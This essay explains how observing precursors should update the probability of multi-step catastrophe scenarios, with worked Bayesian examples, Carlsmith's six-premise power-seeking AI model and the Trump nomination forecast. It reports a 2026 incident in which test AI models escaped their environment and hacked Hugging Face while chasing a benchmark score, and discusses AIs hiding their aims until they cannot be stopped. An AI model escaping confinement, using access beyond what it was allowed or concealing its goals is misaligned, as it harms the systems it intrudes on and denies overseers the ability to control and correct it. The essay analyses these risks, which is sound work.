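# How much observing real precursors should raise the probability of a catastrophe scenario

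## What a multi-step catastrophe scenario is and what counts as a precursor

Many warnings of catastrophe describe several steps that must all happen before the harm occurs. For a nuclear reactor to poison the surrounding countryside, its cooling has to fail, the backup cooling has to fail too, and then the containment building has to leak. Sometimes one of the steps, or something much like it, does happen, and experts disagree about whether to consider the catastrophe more likely. Probability theory limits how much such an observation can change a person's estimate if their beliefs are consistent, but people can still disagree a good deal within those limits.

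A recent case shows how wide the disagreement can be. In July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Helen Toner's *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), the models were trying to get a high score on a set of cybersecurity problems, and once inside they took thousands of actions over several days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. Stories about AI catastrophe often include an AI escaping its confinement, and Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected something like this.

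Reactions to the incident varied. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone at an AI safety organisation who had put p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, at 5 to 15%. After the incident, the same person saw serious loss of control as the default path unless society responds strongly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes AI risk very seriously, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that none of it was "conceptually new or surprising". In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he found it hard "to inhabit the worldview of people who updated on this".

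Others were unmoved for different reasons. Cal Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* blames OpenAI's sloppiness, because the company had set up the system to hack things and it then hacked something. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), listed three updates a person might make. The incident came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected, which is a reason to worry more. But the cyber-defence, which relied on a Chinese model, seemed to have worked, and as far as anyone could tell nobody was harmed, both of which are reasons to worry less. Cowen called the net effect indeterminate.

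### Steps, routes and symptoms

A conjunctive catastrophe scenario happens only if every one of several steps happens, where a step is an event or condition the scenario requires. For example, a scenario in which people drown in a town behind a levee requires that a big storm arrives, the levee fails, and the residents are still at home. Such a scenario cannot be more probable than its least probable step. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* sets out both bounds.

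Most real dangers involve both conditions that must all hold and alternatives, any one of which is enough. A levee, for example, can fail because water runs over the top or because the wall gives way. Engineers draw such structures as fault trees, in which an AND gate joins the required conditions and an OR gate joins the alternatives. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a scenario in which an AI far more intelligent than humans seizes control and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold in that tree, including that somebody builds an AI capable of improving itself into a superintelligence, that containment fails, and that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail. Such an AI could be built in several ways, so no particular way of building it is required.

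The distinction matters because a single vivid story can mislead in two directions. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) accepts the criticism that very specific scenarios contain many burdensome details, each of which could turn out false. It also warns that people who fix on one scenario will miss the others. One story can therefore be improbable even if the catastrophe it ends in is much more likely.

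"Precursor" is a looser word than "step", and safety engineers disagree about what it means. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines precursors deliberately broadly, as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. John Carroll's paper in the same volume, *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, defines them much more strictly, as events that must occur for an accident to happen. That excludes much of what people want to call early warning. For catastrophe scenarios, it is more useful to define a precursor as an observed event that is a step of the scenario, or that is more likely if the scenario is on its way.

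That definition covers three kinds of precursor. The storm is a necessary step, because this disaster cannot happen without it. The collapse of the levee wall is an optional step, because it completes one route to the flood but the other route remains open if the wall holds. A falling barometer is a symptom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes this last example from Richard Jeffrey, who used it in 1969. A drop in air pressure both lowers the mercury and brings the storm, so jamming the barometer would not stop the storm. A symptom can be excellent evidence, sometimes better than a step, but it satisfies none of the conditions the scenario needs.

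The right label depends on both the event and the scenario. An AI that breaks out of a test environment completes a step in a scenario where an AI copies itself across the internet. A scenario where governments and companies gradually hand their decisions over to AI systems they trust doesn't require a break-out, so there the same event is at most a symptom of how poorly developers control what their systems pursue.

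Precursors are easy to confuse with background conditions and near misses. A careless company culture may make accidents more likely without being part of any specific accident sequence, and the National Academy of Engineering's committee kept such background conditions separate from events. The academy's note on definitions describes a near miss as a sequence in which one more event would have caused the accident. By that standard, the first step of a six-step scenario is a precursor but far from a near miss.

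### The rules for combining and revising probabilities

Four rules do nearly all the work, and the levee town is enough to illustrate them. The figures are invented.

The first is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose a dangerous storm has a 10% chance of coming in any week, and the levee fails in 20% of weeks with such a storm and practically never in other weeks. Then the probability of failure given a storm, written P(failure | storm), is 20%, while the overall probability of failure in any week is 2%.

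The chain rule gives the probability that a whole series of steps happens. It multiplies the probability of each step, conditional on all the earlier ones:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If the residents are still at home in half the cases where a storm breaks the levee, the probability of the disaster is 10% × 20% × 50%, or 1% a week. Someone who used the levee's overall 2% chance of failing would get 0.1%, which is ten times too low, because the storm is what makes the levee fail. Steps in a catastrophe scenario often depend on each other like this, and it takes some effort to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened before judging the next one.

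Bayes' rule covers the revision of a probability after an observation. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so that 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability before the observation, and the posterior is the probability after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If the barometer falls before 80% of stormy weeks and 20% of other weeks, the likelihood ratio for a fall is 4. With a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a fall raises the odds of a storm to 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31%.

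People often forget the bottom half of that ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the scenario is false. An observation can fit a frightening scenario perfectly and still be no evidence for it, if it was just as likely with the scenario false. For example, Cowen's point that nobody came to harm is reassuring only to the extent that a harmless first incident is less probable on the way to catastrophe than in a safe world. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that the outermost cloud of a hurricane may also bring just light rain. If dangers of this sort normally start small, the ratio is close to 1 and we learn very little from the lack of victims.

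The expected-evidence rule constrains what a person can expect to learn. The average of one's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must equal one's present probability. For a claim H and an observation E that may or may not come:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

In the example, the barometer falls in 26% of weeks, and the probability of a storm then rises to 31%. In the other 74% of weeks it stays up, and the probability drops to just under 3%. The weighted average is 10%, the same as the initial probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) illustrates a breach of this rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, where both fear and calm in prison counted as proof of guilt. If an incident would count in favour of a catastrophe scenario, a period without incidents has to count against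 it, at least a little. The same reasoning supports a small part of Cowen's argument. A deadly first incident would have been more alarming than a harmless one, so learning that it was harmless must be slightly reassuring to someone who knew only that an incident had happened.

Seeing a precursor may raise a probability by a different amount than not seeing it would lower it. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an analyst who is undecided between two hypotheses about a repeated trial: either the chance of success is exactly one half, or it is unknown and could be anything. Five successes in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis from 50% to 84%. The analyst now gives a sixth success a probability of about 80%. That success would raise the probability of the second hypothesis by only 6 percentage points, to 90%,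 while a failure would lower it by 24, to 60%. When a consistent person strongly expects an observation, seeing it can change their probabilities much less than not seeing it would. Carlsmith, whose numbers follow, later wrote an essay about people who break this rule when they think about AI.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Few catastrophe scenarios have a published probability for every step, but the one in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, does. Carlsmith worries that capable AI systems with faulty objectives would seek power over people, because power helps with almost any objective, and that humans would permanently lose control. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He split the scenario into six premises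 about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
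| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with severe effects, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
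| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his total to above 10%, but he didn't give a new figure for each premise. He treated all these numbers as rough. His low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he warned that multiplying the probabilities of many premises can bias the answer.

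This scenario requires all six premises, but the catastrophe could happen even if some of them are false. People might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if deploying it did not look attractive, or a system too limited to meet the first premise might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore treated the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and thought adding a percentage point or two would be about right. What counts as one step is also partly the analyst's choice. Carlsmith tried dividing the argument into three premises instead, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%.

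Each row also needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that support for one transition in a chain of this kind does not automatically carry over to the whole pathway. The Hugging Face break-in is therefore hard to place in Carlsmith's table. It resembles premise 4 because AI systems took serious actions that nobody intended, but it caused nowhere near a trillion dollars of damage, and whether the models were seeking power or just a good test score is debatable. It may also bear on premise 3, as a sign of how hard such systems are to control, but it does not fully satisfy either premise.

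There are four views on how an observation like this should change the probability of the whole scenario. Some people favour a large update because they think a confirmed step makes the remaining steps more probable and shows that the people who described the scenario understood something. Others favour a small update because they think most of the doubt was always about the steps that nobody has yet observed. A third group thinks people should have updated long ago, when the step became foreseeable, so its arrival should hardly change the estimate of anyone who had been paying attention. Sceptics doubt that the event is a step in the scenario at all.

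## How far one observed step can move the whole scenario

One limit applies to everybody in this dispute, and it follows from Bayes' rule in two lines. Write S for the scenario and E for the observation. In probabilities instead of odds, the rule is:

P(S | E) = P(S) × P(E | S) / P(E)

P(E | S) is the probability of the observation if the scenario comes true. It cannot be more than 1, so:

P(S | E) ≤ P(S) / P(E)

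If E is a necessary step, the scenario never happens without it, so P(E | S) is 1 and the two sides are equal. Seeing the step therefore multiplies the probability of the scenario by 1/P(E), where P(E) is the probability the person gave the step just before learning of it.

In the levee town, the weekly probability was 1% for the disaster and 10% for the storm. When the storm arrives, the probability of disaster rises tenfold, to 10%. The chain rule gives the same result for the two remaining steps, since 20% × 50% is 10%.

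How far a step can move the total depends on how surprising it was. Here is the effect on a scenario that starts at 2%:

| Probability of the step beforehand | Largest possible factor | The 2% scenario becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 2.1% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 4% |
| 20% | 5 | 10% |
| 5% | 20 | 40% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation calls the general version the surprising prediction theorem. When a hypothesis logically implies an observation, the less probable the observation was beforehand, the more strongly it supports the hypothesis. An observation that was already certain gives no support.

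The limit also works as a consistency check. Someone who moves from 10% to 50% after an event must have given that event at most a 20% chance beforehand. If they say they had been expecting it for years, either the earlier 10% was wrong or the later 50% is. Carlsmith points out that, for the same reason, a consistent person should not be able to predict that they will be more worried later.

If a step is not necessary for the scenario, observing it multiplies the scenario's probability by P(E | S)/P(E), which is smaller than the 1/P(E) for a necessary step. The barometer fell before 80% of stormy weeks and in 26% of all weeks, so a fall multiplies the probability of a storm by about 3.1. If it had fallen before every stormy week, and still in 26% of all weeks, the factor would have been 3.8.

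### Why correlation between steps does not raise the limit

Steps in a catastrophe are often correlated, so that one makes the others more likely. This affects the level of P(S), but not the factor by which observing a step multiplies it. In the earlier example, one person used the levee's overall 2% chance of failing and so put the weekly risk of disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%. If neither person changes their model when the storm comes, the mistaken estimate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and so does the careful one, from 1% to 10%.

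The storm really does make a levee failure more probable, but the careful person's 1% already included that.

Suppose the mistaken person sees the storm arrive, remembers that levees fail in storms, and jumps from 0.1% to 10%. The new estimate may well be right, but the storm justifies only a tenfold rise, to 1%. The other tenfold rise corrects an error they could have found before the storm. This kind of jump may be common among people who multiply too many moderate probabilities together, a mistake Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

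### The six AI premises, confirmed one at a time

Each row below uses Carlsmith's figures to show the probability of the whole scenario after everyone learns for certain that one more premise is true. It is the previous probability divided by the probability he gave that premise.

| Premise now known to be true | Its probability beforehand | Factor | Whole scenario afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.1% |
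| 1. Powerful planning AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 1.25 | 9.9% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous, attractive ones | 40% | 2.5 | 24.7% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 1.54 | 38% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 2.5 | 95% |

The first two premises are about technical progress and commercial demand, the subjects of most AI news. Confirming both nearly doubles the total probability. Someone who shared these numbers in 2021 and has since become convinced that powerful AI is coming, and that companies will race to build it, should now put the total at about 10%, unless they have also learned something about the later premises.

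Observing premise 3 or premise 5 multiplies the scenario's probability by the same factor, 2.5, but premise 3 adds about 15 percentage points and premise 5 adds 57. Late steps look far more dramatic than equally surprising early ones because they multiply a larger probability.

The effect of confirming one premise also depends on how confident a person already was in the premises. Someone who gives each of the six a 90% chance starts at 53% for the whole scenario, and confirming any one of them raises that by about 6 percentage points, to 59%. Someone who gives each a 50% chance starts at 1.6%, and confirming one doubles that to 3.1%, a rise of less than 2 points.

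These events may not happen in this order. Suppose the first clear news is that deployed AI systems seeking power have caused a trillion dollars of damage. The four premises up to that point have a joint probability of 13.5%, so premise 4 alone must be at least that probable. Observing it can therefore raise the probability of the whole scenario from 5.1% to at most 5.1%/13.5%, or 38%. A late step can raise the probability this much because it is also evidence for the earlier steps, without which it could hardly have happened.

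Few real events settle a premise completely. No news report will establish that safe AI is much harder to build than dangerous AI (premise 3), but an incident might raise someone's probability for that premise from 40% to 60%. If the incident has no other bearing on the scenario, the scenario's total probability rises in the same proportion, from 5.1% to 7.7%. Even proof of premise 3 would multiply the total by only 2.5.

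This applies to the scenario that needs all six premises. The risk from catastrophes that can happen without one of them need not rise by the same factor.

### Evidence for a part and evidence for the whole

Confirming premise 1 raises the probability of the whole scenario to 7.9%, the product of the other five premises' probabilities. Those five probabilities stay the same, because the observation gives no new reason to believe the other premises.

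Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Pitts, in *Irrelevant conjunction and the ratio measure or historical skepticism*, illustrates it with swans and lions. Seeing white swans should make us more confident that all swans are white and all lions are brave, though most people feel it shouldn't. Suppose each claim starts at 50%, the two are independent, and seeing many white swans raises the swan claim to 80%. The combined claim then rises from 25% to 40%, while the lion claim stays at 50%.

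Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, work out how much the whole gains. Let H be the part that the evidence E supports and X the part that somebody has added. They call X irrelevant if adding it makes no difference to how probable the evidence is:

P(E | H and X) = P(E | H)

That is always true when H logically implies E, as it does when E is simply the step itself. They then prove two things. The part and the whole rise by the same ratio:

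P(H and X | E) / P(H and X) = P(H | E) / P(H)

And in percentage points the whole rises by less, because the gain shrinks in proportion to how doubtful the added part is:

gain of the whole = P(X | H) × gain of the part

For the AI premises, observing that premise 1 is true raises its probability from 65% to 100%, a gain of 35 points. The other five have a joint probability of 7.9% given premise 1, so the probability of catastrophe rises by 7.9% of 35 points, or 2.8 points, from 5.1% to 7.9%. People can accurately describe this same update as making the catastrophe about 50% more likely or as adding less than three percentage points to its probability.

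Philosophers still disagree about which of these measures should count as "confirmation". *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction* treats the smaller gain as the answer to the puzzle, since the whole gets less support than the part. The blog post *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) calls the equal ratio disturbing and agrees with the philosopher Clark Glymour that the proposed solution barely addresses the real problem. Pitts thinks the equal ratio is exactly right, because an irrelevant addition should make no difference. For someone estimating a risk, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because all sides accept the same probabilities and none of the proposed measures turns support for the first step into support for the last.

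The same puzzle arises with contrary evidence. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, imagine a Dr. Cheap whose hypothesis has just run into such evidence. Dr. Cheap adds unrelated hypotheses to it and points out that the evidence lowers the probability of the combination less and less. The loss does shrink in percentage points, but not as a proportion. If new evidence halved the probability of premise 1 from 65% to 32.5%, the probability of the whole AI scenario would also halve. That would be a drop of only 2.6 percentage points, which makes a scenario with many steps look harder to damage than it is.

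Crupi and Tentori prefer a measure that avoids both tricks. When evidence raises a probability, the measure divides the increase by the gap between the original probability and 100%. When evidence lowers a probability, it divides the decrease by the original probability. On this measure, confirming premise 1 closes the whole gap for that premise and about 3% of the gap for the full scenario, while halving the probability of premise 1 is a 50% reduction for both.

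### When a precursor supports the theory behind the story

People who update a lot on a precursor usually do so because they think it vindicates whoever proposed the scenario. This inference is legitimate, and a small model shows how strong it is.

Suppose there are two theories about advanced AI. Under theory A, capable systems tend to pursue goals that their developers can't control. Under theory B, incidents come from ordinary engineering mistakes that developers can fix. The numbers are invented:

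| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of the precursor | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 50% | 1% |

Before the precursor occurs, the probability of catastrophe is 20% × 50% plus 80% × 1%, or 10.8%. There is an 18% chance that A is true and the precursor occurs, and a 24% chance that B is true and it occurs, so its total probability is 42%. If it occurs, the probability of A rises to 18/42, or 43%. The probability of catastrophe then becomes 43% × 50% plus 57% × 1%, or about 22%. This is double the original probability, although the precursor may have no causal connection with the catastrophe.

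If engineering mistakes were common enough to raise the precursor's probability under theory B to 80%, with the other numbers unchanged, its overall probability would be 82%. Observing it would then raise the probability of A only from 20% to 22%, and the probability of catastrophe from 10.8% to about 11.8%. Two people could therefore agree on everything about the dangerous theory, including how likely it is and how bad, and still disagree about whether an incident should double the risk or add one percentage point. Their disagreement would be about how often such incidents happen in a world where AI is fairly safe. Cal Newport's argument that the Hugging Face break-in came from sloppiness at OpenAI is a reason to give the precursor a high probability under theory B.

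The limit from the start of this section still holds. If the precursor's overall probability was 42%, observing it could have raised the scenario's probability from 10.8% to at most 25.7%. If it was 82%, the maximum was 13.2%.

This calculation assumes that the precursor and the catastrophe are independent within each theory, so someone who already knew that theory A was true would still estimate 50% after seeing the precursor. This assumption can be wrong in either direction, because the precursor could make the catastrophe more or less likely within a theory. If the precursor is a necessary step under both theories, the result is the full 25.7%.

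The precursor might instead work as a warning. Carlsmith expects serious AI failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and changed safety standards, and notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. Suppose that under theory A the chance of catastrophe is 45% if the warning comes and 95% if it doesn't, which still averages 50%. Seeing the precursor then takes the total to about 20% instead of 22%, because the good done by the warning offsets a little of the bad news in it.

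### Repeated sightings of the same kind

In the first version of the model, the precursor had a 90% chance of occurring under theory A and a 30% chance under theory B, so observing it tripled the odds of A. Tripling the odds again for each similar event is correct if, under each theory, the new event is independent of the earlier ones and has the same probability as before. In that case, a second sighting raises the probability of theory A to 69% and that of the catastrophe to about 35%.

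A second observation usually isn't independent of the first. A second news report about the same break-in adds nothing, so the estimate stays at 22%. A second break-in by a similar model, in a similar test at the same company, adds a little. Whatever caused the first is probably still there, so a repeat might have a 95% chance under theory A and a 90% chance under theory B. This raises the estimate to just under 23%. Treating the repeat as another factor of three would count the same evidence twice. If the event is a necessary step that has already happened, seeing it again adds nothing more through the 1/P(E) factor.

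Variety makes further evidence valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two ways of supporting the claim that all mammals carry a certain gene. Finding it in tigers and elephants is better evidence than finding it in tigers and lions, because two such different animals were less likely to share it. Likewise, a similar failure in an AI system from another developer, trained by other methods and doing ordinary office work, would be better evidence than one in a system much like the first.

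Double counting can also happen within a single incident. An analyst might decide that a break-in makes safe AI look harder to build, large-scale damage more likely, and recovery less likely, and so raise premises 3, 4 and 5 by a quarter each. Each increase seems modest, but together they multiply the scenario's probability by 1.95. That is consistent only if the analyst had given the incident at most a 51% chance beforehand.

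### Optional steps and precursors that never come

When a catastrophe can happen by several routes, the probability of each needs to be estimated separately. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of a permanent disaster into the probability that it happens through a civilisation-scale catastrophe and the probability that it happens without one, since people might also lose control gradually. These two probabilities can be added without assuming that their causes are independent.

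The same split works for any optional step. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance, with 4 percentage points coming from futures in which an event E happens and 6 from futures in which it doesn't. Suppose also that E has a 20% chance. If E happens, the probability of disaster rises to 4/20, or 20%. If E can no longer happen, it falls to 6/80, or 7.5%. If E were a necessary step with the same 20% chance, observing it would raise the probability of disaster to 50%, and ruling it out would reduce that probability to zero.

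Seeing an optional step can even lower the risk. If only 1 of the 10 points comes from futures that contain E, then seeing E lowers the risk to 5%. For example, the main danger might come from AI systems that conceal their aims until nobody can stop them, while E is a clumsy escape attempt that mostly happens in worlds where the systems are bad at concealment.

By the expected-evidence rule, if a precursor's appearance raises the probability of catastrophe, its absence must lower it. In the two-theory model, when the precursor has a 30% probability under B, its absence lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10.8% to 2.7%. When the precursor has an 80% probability under B, its absence lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6.4%, a drop of more than four points, whereas its appearance raises it by one point.

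We can seldom name a day when a step has definitely failed to appear, so its absence lowers the scenario's probability gradually. Premise 1 has a 65% chance of coming true by 2070. Suppose half of that chance falls before 2045. If 2045 arrives without powerful planning AI, the chance of getting it by 2070 drops to 48%, and the probability of the whole scenario drops from 5.1% to 3.8%. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the later premises would have less time to come true.

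The absence of a precursor is weaker evidence if a dangerous system might hide. Carlsmith argues that an AI system with long-term aims could have reason to behave well long after deployment, until open power-seeking was worth the risk of detection. The two-theory model can include this possibility if the chance of a visible precursor under theory A drops from 90% to 50%, with B back at 30%. Absence then lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 8.4%, instead of 2.7%, and a sighting raises it only to 15.4%, instead of 22%. Anyone who discounts a quiet period because dangerous systems would hide must therefore also discount a visible incident.

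### What people learn along with the step

People who learn that a step happened almost always also learn when and how it happened and what came of it, and a consistent person has to take all of this into account. If the step is necessary for the scenario, the bare fact that it happened can never lower the scenario's probability, because updating divides that probability by P(E), which is at most 1. But learning that the step happened and that people contained it can lower the probability.

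Take a scenario with a 5% chance and a necessary step with a 50% chance. When the step happens, the scenario goes to 10%. Suppose people contain the first occurrence of such a step 80% of the time, but in only 30% of the futures that end in catastrophe, where containment works at first and fails later. Writing K for containment:

P(S | E and K) = P(S) × P(K | S) / (P(E) × P(K | E)) = 5% × 30% / (50% × 80%) = 3.75%

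So if the step is contained, the scenario is less likely than it was before anything happened. If it isn't contained, the probability rises to 35%. Containment has an 80% chance and failure to contain has a 20% chance, so the weighted average of the two probabilities is 10%, the same as if we knew only that the step had happened.

How far a contained incident moves the estimate depends mainly on how many catastrophic futures begin with one. If 76% do, observing a contained incident puts the scenario's probability at 9.5%, barely below the 10% from observing the step alone. Scott Alexander makes essentially this point with his comparison to the edge of a hurricane. Carlsmith also finds it plausible that increasingly severe AI failures will come before any disaster and that people will contain the early ones. In this example, containment brings the estimate below the original 5% only if fewer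 than 40% of catastrophic futures begin with a contained incident.

That threshold depends on how expected the step was, because an expected step raises the scenario's probability only slightly, and reassuring details can more easily outweigh a small increase. If the step had a 90% chance of happening, its arrival raises the scenario only from 5% to 5.6%. Learning that the step was contained then brings the probability back below 5% if fewer than 72% of catastrophic futures begin with a contained step.

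Timing works the same way. Premise 1 has a 65% chance of coming true by 2070, but someone might give it only a 10% chance of coming true by 2030. If it does arrive that early, the observation can raise the scenario's probability by a factor of up to 10, rather than 1.54. The actual factor depends on how common early arrival is among the catastrophic futures. If it occurs in 20% of them, the scenario's probability doubles to about 10%, compared with 7.9% for the premise alone. Someone who always expected a step can therefore still update considerably when it happens, if the date surprised them.

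Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that this calls for a change to Bayes' rule. The standard rule sets the probability of E to 1 and leaves every probability conditional on E as it was. But people who learn that something happened often also revise their view of how it happened, and Yablo's alternative rule allows for both changes at once. The standard rule can handle containment and timing if people have assigned probabilities to those details beforehand. It is harder to apply when an incident happens in a way that nobody had considered.

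## The case for a large update

Carlsmith expects that if dangerous AI is hard to avoid, weaker systems will show signs of the problem first. They might lie to people, break out of contained environments or access resources without permission. He calls such incidents warning shots and writes that they "should get us very worried", because they show how well developers' training methods control what AI systems pursue. Developers will probably build stronger systems by similar methods, so an early incident is also evidence about those systems.

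People who favour a large update apply the same reasoning to catastrophe scenarios in general. The steps often share causes, so whatever produced the first step will probably help produce the next. Someone who described the steps in advance and got the first one right may well understand something that the sceptics missed. Supporters of a large update also distrust the sceptics' low starting probabilities, because anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is very pessimistic about AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast about Donald Trump.

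### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article listing six stages Trump had to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. The table below gives their names, taken from Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Six even chances in a row come to 1 in 64, or about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

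Each stage that Trump passed should have doubled his chances under this scheme. Bettors were far more confident:

| Last stage passed | Chance of nomination under Silver's scheme | Betting markets at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | – |
| Free-for-all | 3.1% | – |
| Heightened scrutiny | 6.3% | 34% in mid-January, 51% on the day of the Iowa caucuses |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 12.5% | about 80% at the end of February |
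| Winnowing | 25% | 70–79% for most of March, 56% on 1 April |
| Delegate accumulation | 50% | – |
| Endgame | 100% | – |

The January figure is from The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite to win the GOP*, and the Iowa figure is from the same magazine's *Donald Trump now has a 51 percent chance of winning the GOP race*. HuffPost reported the February and March odds, and Political Wire (2016) reported the 1 April odds.

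Silver himself didn't stick to the scheme. In early January, before Iowa voted, he gave Trump a 12 or 13% chance, according to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016). That was already about twice what the scheme implied.

Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast in March 2016, when Trump had passed four stages and the markets gave him a 74% chance. He accepted that a low number in August might have been reasonable, since Trump had surprised a lot of people, but he objected to giving Trump only a 50% chance at each of the last two stages. He argued that Trump's success in the first four stages showed he was clearly a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed. To match the markets, the last two probabilities had to be something like 90% and 80%.

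The markets are an imperfect measure. On 1 April, they gave Trump a 56% chance and also put the chance that the party convention would need more than one ballot at 63%. Silver, quoted by Political Wire, argued that these numbers didn't make much sense together. Even if Trump won whenever the first ballot was decisive, that would account for only 37 of the 56 percentage points. The other 19 would have to come from contested conventions, so he would have to win at least 30% of those.

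Correcting the last two stages also removes only part of Silver's error. If Trump had a 6.25% chance of passing the first four stages and a 74% chance of passing the last two, his chance at the outset was 4.6%. That is almost three times Silver's number but still low. Anyone who thinks the right figure for August 2015 was 10% or more must also think that Silver underestimated Trump's chances in the first four stages.

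Silver later agreed. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that in May 2016 he called his early forecasts educated guesses that weren't based on a statistical model, and wrote that there were too few past cases to justify so low a number. He thought 10 to 12% would have been better. A reader of the neuroscientist Sam Wang's election blog explained that range. Silver had counted six to eight earlier candidates of Trump's type, all of whom lost. If every possible success rate is equally likely at the start, the next such candidate has a 1 in 8 chance of winning after six failures and a 1 in 10 chance after eight.

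Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, criticized Silver's new number as high enough to be less embarrassing and low enough to stay credible, and doubted that Silver would have revised it if Trump had lost. That is a fair complaint about any starting number that someone changes after seeing the result.

### How multiplying goes wrong

The simplest of the several mistakes Yudkowsky describes is to use the overall probability of a later step instead of its probability given the earlier steps. The person in the levee town made this mistake by forgetting that storms break levees. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver made it too, by picturing Trump collecting delegates as the candidate he seemed to be in August 2015 rather than as one who had just won a string of primaries.

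People who know the rule can still get this wrong, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one. Yudkowsky's harshest example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's model of whether cryonics would work, meaning whether people frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman had listed things that could go wrong and given each a probability. A commenter defending the criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of Yudkowsky's essay points out that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also make it more likely that somebody develops the technology for revival. Working out consequences like this for about thirty linked probabilities is very hard.

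Another mistake comes from people's reluctance to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% for any step will give a ten-step scenario at most 11%, even if the scenario is almost certain. Studies of overconfidence can make this worse, because readers become wary of high probabilities when they learn that events they call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time. A sceptic who wants a low estimate can also keep adding steps to reduce it.

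In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) denied most of the charges. He had explained in a footnote to his original post that all his estimates were conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. For example, he gave a low probability to revival being too expensive because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before building the model how high the result had to be for him to sign up. He conceded that it is really hard to imagine having already seen several surprising things happen, and took this as a reason to trust such models less.

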